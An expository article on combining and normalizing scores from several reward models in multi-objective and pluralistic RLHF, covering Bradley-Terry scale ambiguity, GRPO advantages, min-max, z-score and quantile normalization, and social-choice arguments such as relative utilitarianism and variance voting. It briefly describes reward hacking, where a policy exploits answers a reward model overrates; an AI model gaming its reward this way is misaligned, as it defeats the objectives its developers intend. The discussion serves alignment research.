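# Normalizing the Outputs of Multiple Reward Models in Multi-Objective and Pluralistic Alignment

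## Why the scores of separate reward models cannot simply be added

Reward normalization rescales the scores from several reward models so that a training procedure can combine them. It is used in the last stage of building a language model. A model that has learned to predict text and follow instructions still gives many answers that people dislike, so developers train it further on feedback about which answers people prefer. Because this training produces too many answers to judge by hand, developers collect a smaller set of human judgments and use it to build a reward model. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people would probably choose. Developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and call the language model being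 trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to each prompt.

One reward model often does not cover everything that matters. In multi-objective alignment, a developer builds a separate reward model for each objective, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In one form of pluralistic alignment, each group of people who give feedback gets its own reward model, because the groups disagree in ways the developer does not want to average away. In both cases every answer receives several scores, but training needs a single score. The developer cannot simply add the scores, even with larger weights for the more important ones, because the usual way of training reward models does not give the scores a common unit.

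### The weighted-sum objective

With n reward models r₁, …, rₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ, the usual combination for a prompt x and an answer y is

r(x, y) = w₁ r₁(x, y) + … + wₙ rₙ(x, y).

Combining several scores into one number, by any method, is called scalarization. *SAW* (2026) notes that developers normally fix the weight of each score before training starts, and proposes varying the weights instead. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026), which deals with image generators, uses weights that add up to 1 and represent how much one user cares about each objective.

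Training does not maximize this sum alone. Reward models make mistakes, and training tends to push a policy toward exactly those answers that a reward model overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. Most procedures therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the reference policy π₀, the model as it was before reward training:

maximize, over policies π: the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

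KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones, and the coefficient β sets how much that movement costs. The penalty can limit reward hacking but does not correct the reward model's errors, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out. If the policy can take any form at all, the problem has an exact solution, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*:

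π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's combined score. Because the exponent contains w₁ · r₁, multiplying r₁ by a constant c has the same effect as multiplying its weight w₁ by c. A weight therefore indicates a reward's importance only once the reward's scale is fixed. For example, if two rewards each have a weight of 0.5 but one has a scale ten times as wide as the other, the developer gets the policy that equal scales would have produced with weights of 0.91 and 0.09 and a much weaker KL penalty.

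Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, describe the same difficulty for people with different rewards, in a setting without the KL penalty. Doubling a person's reward or adding a constant to it does not change the policy that is best for that person, so watching how the person acts cannot reveal which version of the reward is correct. Yet the policy that maximizes the sum of everyone's rewards may change. They connect this with an old doubt among economists and moral philosophers about comparing one person's utility with another's, and they strongly prefer methods whose result does not depend on affine transformations (multiplying by a positive constant and adding another).

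### What pairwise comparisons leave undetermined

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A labeler sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the reward model adjusts its scores until they predict these choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. As Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it gives each item a positive strength and lets the chance that one item beats another equal its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of an answer is e raised to its score, the formula becomes

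P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all labeled pairs.

Only the difference between two scores enters this formula. Adding a constant C to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change that difference, since (r(y) + C) − (r(y′) + C) = r(y) − r(y′). The constant can vary from prompt to prompt. A reward model that scores two answers at 3 and 4 fits the labels exactly as well as one that scores them at 103 and 104, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

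The free constant is fairly harmless in a weighted sum. It shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount, which changes neither their order nor the probabilities in the exact solution above, because those must add up to 1. It does harm when a developer combines reward models by their minimum or median. Eisenstein and colleagues observe that if the models have different constants, the lowest of their scores is meaningless. They add a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores toward zero. Reward models trained on ratings of single answers, for example for toxicity, have no free constant. The constant also matters when a developer pools scores from many prompts to measure a scale, as discussed in the section "Measuring the scale on one prompt or across all prompts".

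The size of the gaps is the harder matter. Solving the formula for the gap gives

r(y) − r(y′) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of labels that favor y. If 73% of the labels agree that y is better, the gap is 1. If 95% agree, it is 2.94. So the gap records how consistent the labels are, and labels can be inconsistent because the two answers are close in quality or because the labelers were tired, hurried or poorly instructed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows the effect in a simulation whose labels come from a known reward. Dividing every gap by a "temperature" T before applying σ makes the labels noisier. Doubling T has the same effect as halving every gap: a pair that the simulated labeler had judged correctly 90% of the time now comes out right only 75% of the time. A reward model fitted to the noisier labels would have gaps half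 as wide, although the underlying values had not moved.

Consumer choice researchers met this problem decades earlier. Swait and Louviere (1993), in a paper on the scale parameter of logit models (the family that includes Bradley-Terry), warned that the unit of the utility scale is inversely related to the variance of the error, and that few people in marketing research recognized this. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* lets this scale differ between consumers. Some people choose more randomly, which shrinks all of their estimated preferences together.

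Reward models fitted to different people's choices can differ in scale because some people choose more consistently than others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalyzes a data set in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenter set the angles, so the true difference in each pair is known. The multiplier that converts this difference into the log-odds of a correct choice ranged from 0.45 for the least consistent person to 2.70 for the most consistent. With one step of true difference, the first would be correct about 61% of the time and the second about 94%. Reward models fitted separately to these two people's choices would differ in scale by a factor of six, even though the bars were the same. Although judging angles differs from judging answers, Xing's algebra applies to both. Labels determine only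 the product of the labeler's consistency and the difference in value, and collecting more labels cannot separate the two.

Labelers of language-model answers also vary in how often they agree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate set of labelers 77.3%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a range from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the most difficult comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. If two labelers each independently pick y with the formula's probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². On the rough assumption that all pairs are alike, 65% agreement corresponds to p = 0.77 and a gap of 1.2, and 85% agreement to p =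 0.92 and a gap of 2.4. Part of this doubling comes from the answers themselves, since difficult comparisons tend to involve answers of similar quality, and the rest comes from the labelers.

Now suppose that a developer cares equally about harmlessness and clarity. Trained labelers with a checklist judge a pair of answers for harmlessness, and 95% of their labels favor y. A hurried crowd judges the same pair for clarity, and 73% of its labels favor y′. Adding the two reward models gives y a lead of 2.94 − 1 = 1.94. If the crowd had been as consistent as the trained labelers, the sum would have been a tie. The reward models of two groups of people behave in the same way, and the group with the more consistent labels has the greater pull. (Whether consistent labels are a sign of stronger feeling, and so deserve that pull, is a question for the section "Scales taken from the preference model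 or the reference policy".)

Learning the weights also brings back the ambiguity. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer how much a user cares about each of up to 29 rewards from the user's choices between answers. Multiplying all the weights and the temperature by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so they require the weights to add up to 1. They also standardize each reward beforehand because the rewards differ in scale.

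So far, the labels behind each reward model have been equally consistent for every pair of answers. When consistency varies between pairs, the ranking can be wrong as well as the scale. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Most labels favor the better answer in every pair, but labelers distinguish the middle answer from the worst far more easily than they distinguish either from the best, so the log-odds for that pair are five times as large as for the others. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are then in the ratio 8 to 10 to 0, which ranks the middle answer first. None of the normalizations below can repair this, because they all preserve the reward model's ranking of the answers.

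Real votes depart slightly from the Bradley-Terry model. Xing tested 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, and found that 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was circular, meaning that no single set of scores can reproduce it. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%. Using scores anyway lost 0.0034 bits per comparison. However, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when the fit is imperfect, the scores depend on which answers the labelers compared. Halpern and colleagues describe an idealized case, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, in which training ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn comparison answer. This is the Borda count of voting theory. Two reward models trained on different collections of answers can therefore differ even if the same people labeled both.

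### How far apart the scales lie in practice

Some reward models are defined on different scales. *SCORE* (2025), a method for generating audio from a text description, combines a measure of how well the sound matches the text, which runs from 0 to 1, with a measure of production quality, which runs from 0 to 10 and mostly falls between 5 and 7. To correct the mismatch, it standardizes both with statistics from the training set.

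Other mismatches appear only when one runs the models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five widely used open reward models on pairs of sentences about people in various occupations, differing only in the person's gender, and measured the gap between the two scores. The average margin per occupation was 0.002 for ArmoRM-8B, 1.253 for Skywork-8B and 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B. The paper attributes the last figure to that model's unbounded scale, and a second measure, which counts only which sentence scored higher, supports this. Eurus was less biased than Skywork on that measure, with log-odds of 0.601 (toward the female version) against −1.012 (toward the male version), even though its margins were more than twenty times as wide. If the two models' raw scores were added with equal weights, Eurus's scores would determine the result of nearly all these comparisons.

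Rescaling a reward has the same effect as changing its weight, so a developer could in principle try out weights until the trained policy looks balanced, which amounts to choosing a normalization by trial and error. In practice, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) found such weights extremely hard to tune. It trained an image generator on a Bradley-Terry preference score together with a checklist score made of zeros and ones, and the reward with the highest variance dominated the combination. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) likewise warns that summing rewards with different native scales can make the total unstable and difficult to optimize. A fixed weight also cannot adjust to a scale that changes from one prompt to the next.

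### Group-based training

Many current systems use a training algorithm that already contains a normalization of its own, which is easily confused with the normalization of separate rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from the DeepSeekMath project, works as follows in Lambert's account. For each prompt the policy produces a group of answers. The reward function scores them all, and each answer receives an advantage:

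advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and the KL penalty is added directly to the objective. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to prompts on which nearly all answers score alike, so a variant called Dr. GRPO omits it.

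The simplest way to use several reward models is to feed the weighted sum of their scores into GRPO as rᵢ. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then removes the scale of the sum, so multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the advantages unchanged. The division can't correct for differences in scale between the rewards, because their scores have already been added together.

### Three ways to put scores on one scale

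The scores have to be normalized before they are added. All the common methods first compute statistics from a reference sample of N answers, which may be the group of answers to one prompt, a training batch or a whole data set.

Min-max normalization sends the lowest score in the sample to 0 and the highest to 1:

(r(y) − min) / (max − min).

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) applies it to each reward model over an entire data set. The moral argument for it is that everyone's best and worst outcomes should count equally. A later section explains this argument.

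Z-score normalization subtracts the mean m of the sample and divides by its standard deviation s:

(r(y) − m) / s, where s is the square root of the average of (r − m)² over the sample.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the rewards equal variance, which some voting theorists also defend. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) computes the mean and standard deviation over a training batch, and adds 0.000001 to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero when all answers score the same. *DARC* (2026) computes them separately for each prompt, because reward models may differ in offset as well as in scale. It calculates the variance by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of scores minus one, which doesn't affect comparisons between rewards measured on the same number of scores.

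Quantile normalization replaces a score by the share of the sample that scores no higher:

(number of answers in the sample with a score of at most r(y)) / N.

Min-max and z-score normalization are affine transformations, so they preserve the relative distances between answers' scores: a gap three times as large as another stays three times as large. Quantile normalization keeps only the order of the answers. If there are no ties, it replaces each score with the answer's rank, counted from the bottom, divided by the number of answers.

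### Six answers and two reward models

Even in a small example, which answer scores highest can depend on the method. Two reward models, A and B, have scored six answers to one prompt, and the developer considers both models equally important. The six answers are also the reference sample. The last five columns give the combined scores, with the highest in bold.

| Answer | A | B | A + B | 2A + B | Min-max sum | Z-score sum | Rank sum |
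|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 6 | 16 | **26** | **1.30** | 1.12 | 9 |
| Q | 2 | 20 | **22** | 24 | 1.20 | **1.33** | 9 |
| R | 8 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 1.20 | 0.93 | **10** |
| S | 7 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 8 |
| T | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | −1.66 | 3 |
| U | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | −2.22 | 3 |

The raw sum ranks Q first, but doubling A's scores puts P first, even though it changes nothing about what A's labelers preferred. With β = 2 and equal starting probabilities, the exact solution given earlier makes Q about 20 times as probable as P under the raw sum, while after the doubling P is 2.7 times as probable as Q. GRPO's normalization does not prevent this change. With these six answers as the group, doubling A's scores raises P's advantage from 0.51 to 0.93 and lowers Q's from 1.36 to 0.72.

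For the affine methods, the ranking of P and Q depends only on the factor by which a method stretches A relative to B. P overtakes Q when this factor exceeds 1.75. Min-max normalization divides A by its range of 10 and B by its range of 20, so its factor is 2 and P comes first, as if the developer had doubled A. Z-scores divide by the standard deviations, 3.82 for A and 6.07 for B, so their factor is 1.59 and Q comes first. Neither ranking is very robust. Under z-scores, for example, P would come first if the developer gave A a weight one fifth larger than B's.

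R wins when the answers are compared by rank, because it is second on both rewards, while P and Q are each first on one and fourth on the other. No choice of weights on the raw scores could make R win, since Q beats it at any factor below 1.75 and P beats it at any factor above that. This happens even though no other answer is better than R on both rewards.

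## Equal ranges: min-max normalization and relative utilitarianism

If each reward model represents a group of people, then after min-max normalization, moving from any group's worst answer in the reference sample to its best raises that group's contribution to the total by exactly 1. No group gets a wider range because its labels were more consistent or its reward model happens to produce large numbers.

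Equal ranges also prevent the simplest kind of manipulation, which is inflating one's scores. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, reviews the reasons for putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, with either a fixed range or a fixed sum. Without a common scale, a rule that maximizes total utility favors whoever reports the largest numbers. If the rule divides goods, for example, a person who claims the highest utility for every item receives them all. Min-max normalization removes this advantage, because multiplying all of a reward model's scores by 10 also multiplies its range by 10, which leaves the normalized scores unchanged.

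Equal ranges make the weights easier to choose when a developer combines objectives instead of groups. The weight of clarity becomes the value of moving from the least clear answer to the clearest. If moving from the most harmful answer to the most harmless matters a hundred times as much, the weights are 1 for clarity and 100 for harmlessness.

Aziz adds a guarantee for imperfect optimization. If an option reaches 80% of the highest possible total of normalized utilities, no other option can give every person at least 25% more utility than the first option does and someone more than that. This stays true when each person's utilities are multiplied by any positive number, so it doesn't depend on comparing utilities between people. The same proof works for a sum with any positive weights, so the guarantee is not a reason to prefer equal ranges.

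### Relative utilitarianism and its axioms

Economists call the corresponding rule for people relative utilitarianism. It rescales each person's utility u to run from 0 to 1 and picks the option y with the highest sum:

W(y) = Σᵢ (uᵢ(y) − min uᵢ) / (max uᵢ − min uᵢ).

The minimum and maximum are taken over all the options. The utilities come from choices between lotteries, as in the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If someone finds an option exactly as good as a 70% chance of their best option and a 30% chance of their worst, that option's normalized utility is 0.7.

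Equal ranges could still be one arbitrary convention among several, so economists have tried to derive them from more basic principles. They start from John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If each person's preferences over lotteries, and society's, satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and society prefers one lottery to another whenever someone does and nobody has the opposite preference, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem leaves the weights open, and Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that they may even depend on what people prefer. A planner could give almost no weight to a person for having bad taste, or extra weight to someone whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's.

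Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the weights from weakened versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow had proved that no rule for combining people's preferences can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that society's choice among some options not depend on what people think of any others. But measuring how strongly a person prefers one option to another requires comparing them with further options, such as the lottery above. Dhillon and Mertens therefore dropped mainly the part of the condition that makes society ignore the intensity of preferences, and proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the remaining axioms.

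Börgers and Choo reach the same rule with simpler axioms. They consider the planner's rate of exchange between two people, say Ann and Ben. To move one percentage point of probability from Ben's worst outcome to his best, how much probability would the planner move from Ann's best outcome to her worst? Three axioms determine the answer:

- Separability: the rate depends only on Ann's and Ben's preferences. This excludes extra weight for people who differ from the rest.
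- Invariance: some options are redundant, because each person regards them as equivalent to a lottery over the other options. If people change their minds only about redundant options, the rate stays the same. Together with separability, this turns out to imply that nobody's weight can depend on their preferences at all, so the planner cannot mark anyone down for bad taste.
- Anonymity: the planner treats everyone alike. The rate is then exactly 1.

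The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it does not apply to a developer with two reward models.

*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) adds one axiom to Harsanyi's. Suppose Ann prefers lottery p to lottery q, Ben prefers q to p, and everyone else is indifferent. If Ann's and Ben's preferences are equally strong, society must be indifferent too. The paper measures strength on the normalized scale. Ann's preference has a strength of 0.2 if getting p instead of q is worth as much to her as moving 20 percentage points of probability from her worst outcome to her best.

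Most of the argument depends on that measure, which makes the distance between best and worst equally large for everyone. Karni and Weymark call this a normative judgment and acknowledge that it treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not. Someone who barely cares which answer the model gives has as much influence as someone to whom it matters a great deal. A developer can use the axioms to see which principles come with equal ranges, but not to prove that this equal influence is fair.

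### From best and worst outcomes to sampled scores

This theory fits language models in part, because a policy is a lottery over answers and its average reward has the form of an expected utility. But a Bradley-Terry score records how consistently labelers chose between answers, so it is not a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. A normalized score of 0.7 means that an answer lies 70% of the way up a log-odds scale, but the labelers were never asked whether they would exchange that answer for a 70% chance of the best answer and a 30% chance of the worst.

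A prompt also has a practically unlimited number of possible answers. The worst may be gibberish or abuse, and nobody may ever have written the best. Min-max normalization uses the lowest and highest scores in the developer's sample, and the gap between them grows with the sample size. For normally distributed scores, the range averages about 3.1 standard deviations for 10 answers, 5.0 for 100 and 6.5 for 1,000. A reward model normalized on 10 answers would therefore have about twice the influence of an identical one normalized on 1,000.

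Measuring both reward models on the same answers solves this only if their score distributions have similar shapes. Suppose the helpfulness scores are normally distributed, while the clarity scores are uniformly distributed between two fixed limits, with the same standard deviation. On 10 answers, the average range is about 3.1 standard deviations for helpfulness and 2.8 for clarity. On 1,000 answers, the averages are 6.5 and 3.5, because the clarity scores can't go beyond their limits. After min-max normalization, the clarity scores are therefore about 1.1 times as spread out as the helpfulness scores in the small sample and 1.9 times in the large one. The range also varies more by chance in small samples. With 10 normal draws, it typically differs from its average by about a quarter.

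### How three systems set their ranges

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, train one policy that takes the desired weights in its prompt, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. Their method, MO-ODPO, first scales all rewards linearly to roughly 0 to 1. For each training prompt, the policy generates two answers and the reward models score both. Training then makes the answer with the higher weighted sum of scaled rewards more probable relative to the other.

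Without this kind of scaling, the weights could lose their effect. If the helpfulness model favored one answer by 10 points and the harmlessness model favored the other by 1, the first answer would score higher overall whether a user gave helpfulness a weight of 0.1 or 0.9.

The range has to come from outside the pair. Within a pair, min-max normalization turns each reward into a 0 and a 1, so whenever two objectives disagreed, the one with the larger weight would win, however small its gap. MO-ODPO achieved better trade-offs than most of the methods Gupta and colleagues compared it with, but they applied the same scaling to all of them, so the comparison says nothing about the scaling itself. (A test from October 2026, described in the section "How much the choice of normalization changes the trained policy", does compare min-max normalization with a substitute.)

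A method from 2024 used ranges to turn a user's weights into target scores. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, added to each training prompt the scores that its answer had received, converted to z-scores, so that the model learned to give answers with requested scores. To use such a model, one has to decide which scores to request for given weights. The simplest rule is

target = min + w · (max − min),

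with the minimum and maximum of each reward taken from the training set. With two rewards weighted 0.5 each, this requests an answer halfway up both ranges, even when a better answer on both is possible. The method therefore requests the maximum for every reward whose weight is at least 1/N, where N is the number of rewards, and a fraction N · w of the range for the others. Equal weights now request the maximum on both rewards. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 request the maximum on one and 60% of the range on the other.

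Yang and colleagues found that this rule gave better trade-offs than the linear one on an assistant task and a summarization task. Both rules use the same ranges, so the improvement came from how the method translated the weights. Under either rule, the single highest-scoring answer in the training set defines the maximum for every prompt.

Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, took the top of the scale from a trained policy instead of a sample. Their agents act in small simulated worlds, for example delivering packages, helping people and cleaning tiles. MORAL learns a reward function from each expert's demonstrations, along with a policy πᵢ that imitates that expert. It then divides the reward by the absolute value of J(πᵢ), the total reward that the imitating policy collects:

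normalized rᵢ = rᵢ / |J(πᵢ)|.

MORAL did this because it infers the weights from an expert's choices between pairs of behaviors, and if the rewards were very large, a single choice could rule out most of the possible weights.

A policy trained on one objective probably comes closer to the best attainable outcome than the best of a few samples does. But MORAL's formula doesn't subtract a minimum, so adding a constant to a reward changes its scale. If the imitating policy collects 2 over 50 steps, adding 1 to the reward of each step raises the total to 52 and makes the normalized gaps 26 times smaller. This constant is arbitrary in Bradley-Terry reward models, so a developer using the formula with them would have to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of the reference policy. Ranges between policies come up again in the discussion of weight interpolation in the section "Combining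 policies instead of scores".

### Answers that nobody would choose

In the previous section's six-answer table, P had the highest min-max sum. If we add a seventh answer, V, that scores −10 on A and 0 on B, no other answer scores lower than V on either reward, so V is dominated and no sensible rule would pick it. But adding V doubles A's range from 10 to 20, which halves A's weight in the sum and puts Q ahead of P. Any added answer that scored below about −1.4 on A would also have put Q ahead.

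| Answer | A | B | Min-max sum, six answers | Min-max sum with V | Sum with frontier ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 6 | **1.30** | 1.30 | **1.00** |
| Q | 2 | 20 | 1.20 | **1.60** | **1.00** |
| R | 8 | 8 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 0.89 |
| S | 7 | 7 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| T | 0 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| U | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| V | −10 | 0 | – | 0.00 | −1.93 |

V also affects z-scores. It lowers the factor by which they stretch A relative to B from 1.59 to 1.00, although Q was already ahead.

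Arrow made this objection in 1951, calling the rule of summing utilities on a 0-to-1 scale "extremely unsatisfactory". In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) trace his complaint to the rule's dependence on dominated options. Their measure avoids this dependence by computing each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, the set of options and lotteries where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. They derive the measure from six axioms, including a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

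In the table, the frontier consists of P, Q and the lotteries between them. R is not on it, because choosing P three times out of four and Q otherwise matches R's score of 8 on A and beats it on B, with an average of 9.5. On the frontier, A runs from 2 to 10 and B from 6 to 20, with or without V. But P and Q now tie, because P gets 1 + 0 and Q gets 0 + 1. This happens whenever two equally weighted rewards have a frontier that is a straight line between two answers, so the developer then needs another reason to choose.

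Frontier ranges also depend heavily on the highest-scoring answers. A developer sees only a sample of these, and they are the answers a reward model is most likely to overrate. With many reward models, restricting the range to undominated answers has little effect, since an answer that comes first on any one model is undominated.

A cruder remedy is to replace the minimum and maximum with percentiles, such as the 5th and 95th. For normally distributed scores, these are 3.3 standard deviations apart, and the gap does not keep growing as the sample gets larger. A few terrible answers can no longer set the scale, though many still could. Developers must also decide what to do with scores outside these limits. If they cap them at 0 and 1, the policy gains nothing by pushing a reward past the 95th percentile. This may limit reward hacking, but it also hides real differences among the best answers.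 If they leave the scores uncapped, the distance from worst to best is no longer equal for all rewards, and the moral argument for equal ranges no longer applies exactly.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, defend this dependence on which options are included. In their example, five kindergarten children face two options. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer x. To see why y is better, one has to know how the four would rank options in which they themselves died. Nobody would choose those options, but including them extends the range of each of the four children so that one toy is a tiny part of it, while the fifth child's whole range is at stake.

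On this view V is informative, because if answers can be as bad as −10 on A, P's lead of 8 points over Q on A is a smaller part of what is at stake. Peitler and Schlag require that an option not affect the result if each person regards it as equal to some lottery over the other options. An answer scoring 0 on both A and B would therefore have changed nothing, but V may affect the result because it scores below every other answer on A.

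They then derive two versions of relative utilitarianism, which differ in the options that set the range. One uses the menu, meaning the options currently available, and the other uses all options possible in the setting. Both proofs also work for two people, provided there are at least eight possible options.

For reward models, the choice between these versions matters during training. If the range comes from the policy's current answers, it changes as the policy improves. Once the policy stops giving answers like V, A's range shrinks from 20 to 10, A's effective weight doubles, and P replaces Q as the winner, although no answer's raw score has changed. A fixed reference sample prevents this, but someone has to decide which terrible answers belong in it. A developer could make A count for less by including a few answers that do very badly on A. Peitler and Schlag warn of a similar problem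 in a related theory, where the planner chooses the reference set freely and could justify nearly any decision by picking the right set.

### The incentive to exaggerate

Equal ranges stop people from gaining influence by multiplying all their scores, but not by moving their middle scores toward 0 or 1. Suppose the people behind B, whose favorite is Q, know that P is about to win with the original six answers. If they give 20 to Q and 0 to everything else, B still runs from 0 to 20, so min-max normalization does not correct for the change. P's total falls from 1.30 to 1.00, Q's stays at 1.20, and Q wins. If the people behind A respond by giving 10 to P and 0 to the rest, P and Q tie at 1, and R, which was second on both rewards, gets 0.

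Labelers who only choose between pairs of answers cannot give an answer a zero, but a coordinated group could get a similar result by always choosing Q over any other answer and flipping a coin between the others. The reward model would learn a high score for Q and nearly equal scores for the rest.

Exaggeration need not lead to a bad outcome. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* analyzes a game in which several people each report a utility function and relative utilitarianism determines how goods are divided among them. Sobel proves that the divisions people would reach by trading from equal budgets, according to their true preferences, are equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own report given the others' reports. Under certain conditions, these are the only equilibria in which people do not randomize. The result depends on having goods that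 people can split and trade, which groups that disagree about one answer to a prompt do not have.

A reward can also have extreme scores for reasons that aren't strategic. A checklist that gives passing answers 1 and failing answers 0 already uses both ends of the scale. If half of the answers pass, its standard deviation is 0.5. A normally distributed reward measured on 100 answers has a standard deviation of about 0.2 after min-max normalization. The two rewards have equal ranges, but the checklist's scores are two and a half times as spread out, so it will decide most of the comparisons where the two disagree.

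## Equal variances: z-scores and variance voting

Z-scores remove the checklist's advantage by giving both rewards the same variance, but they make the ranges unequal. Going from the worst answer to the best now adds 2 points to the total for the checklist and about 5 for the other reward. Whether equal variances or equal ranges are fairer depends on what equal influence means, which philosophers have studied in work on moral uncertainty.

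Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, consider a person who is unsure which of several moral theories is right. The person has a credence in each theory (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) and wants to pick the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of the theories' scores. Each theory's scores, like different people's utilities, have an arbitrary scale, so the person has to choose a normalization first. Cotton-Barratt et al. judge normalizations by "equal say", meaning that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions, and tentatively conclude that giving the theories' scores equal variances satisfies this best. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call the resulting rule variance voting.

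One objection is that a person can be treated unfairly but a theory can't. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, perhaps its scores should be close together. MacAskill and his coauthors reply that when no fact determines how two theories compare, neither can be said to have higher stakes, so the method should at least be neutral between them. For reward models, the criterion fits groups of people better than objectives, because a group has a claim to equal influence, while nobody is wronged if clarity counts for less than harmlessness.

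### Lopsided scores and extreme scores

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli had both criticized equal ranges as arbitrary. One could just as well equalize the distance from the worst option to the mean, as one of Sen's examples in effect does, or from the mean to the best option, as Sepielli suggested.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that these two alternatives fail a simple test. Suppose one reward gives nine answers a 10 and one answer a 0, while another gives nine answers a 0 and one a 10. The two are mirror images, so neither should have more influence. But the distance from the mean to the best answer is 1 for the first reward and 9 for the second, so equalizing that distance would stretch the first nine times as much as the second. Equalizing the distance from the worst answer to the mean would do the reverse. Equalizing ranges or variances passes the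 test, because both are the same for the two rewards.

Their case against equal ranges concerns the scores between the extremes. Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. She can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. With equal ranges, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must not lie. Even a credence of 0.000001% in the absolutist theory would be enough to rule out the lie. This happens because her actual choices cover only a tiny part of the utilitarian range, while many of them cover the entire absolutist range.

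For reward models, switching from min-max normalization to z-scores multiplies each reward by the ratio of its range to its standard deviation. If half of one reward's scores are 0 and half are 10, the standard deviation is 5 and the ratio is 2, the lowest possible. If a second reward has six scores, one of them 10 and the rest 0, the standard deviation is 3.7 and the ratio is 2.7. The switch therefore raises the second reward's weight relative to the first by about a third.

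| Scores in the reference sample | Standard deviation after min-max | Range ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Half at the bottom, half at the top | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| One of six at the top, the rest at the bottom | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Spread evenly over the range | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 100 normally distributed scores (average) | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| One of 100 at the top, the rest at the bottom | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| One of 100 at each end, the rest in the middle | 0.07 | 14.1 |

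In the six-answer example, the ratio is 2.6 for A and 3.3 for B, which scores Q at 20, far above the other answers. Z-scores therefore raise B's weight relative to A's by a factor of 1.26, which is enough to make Q win instead of P.

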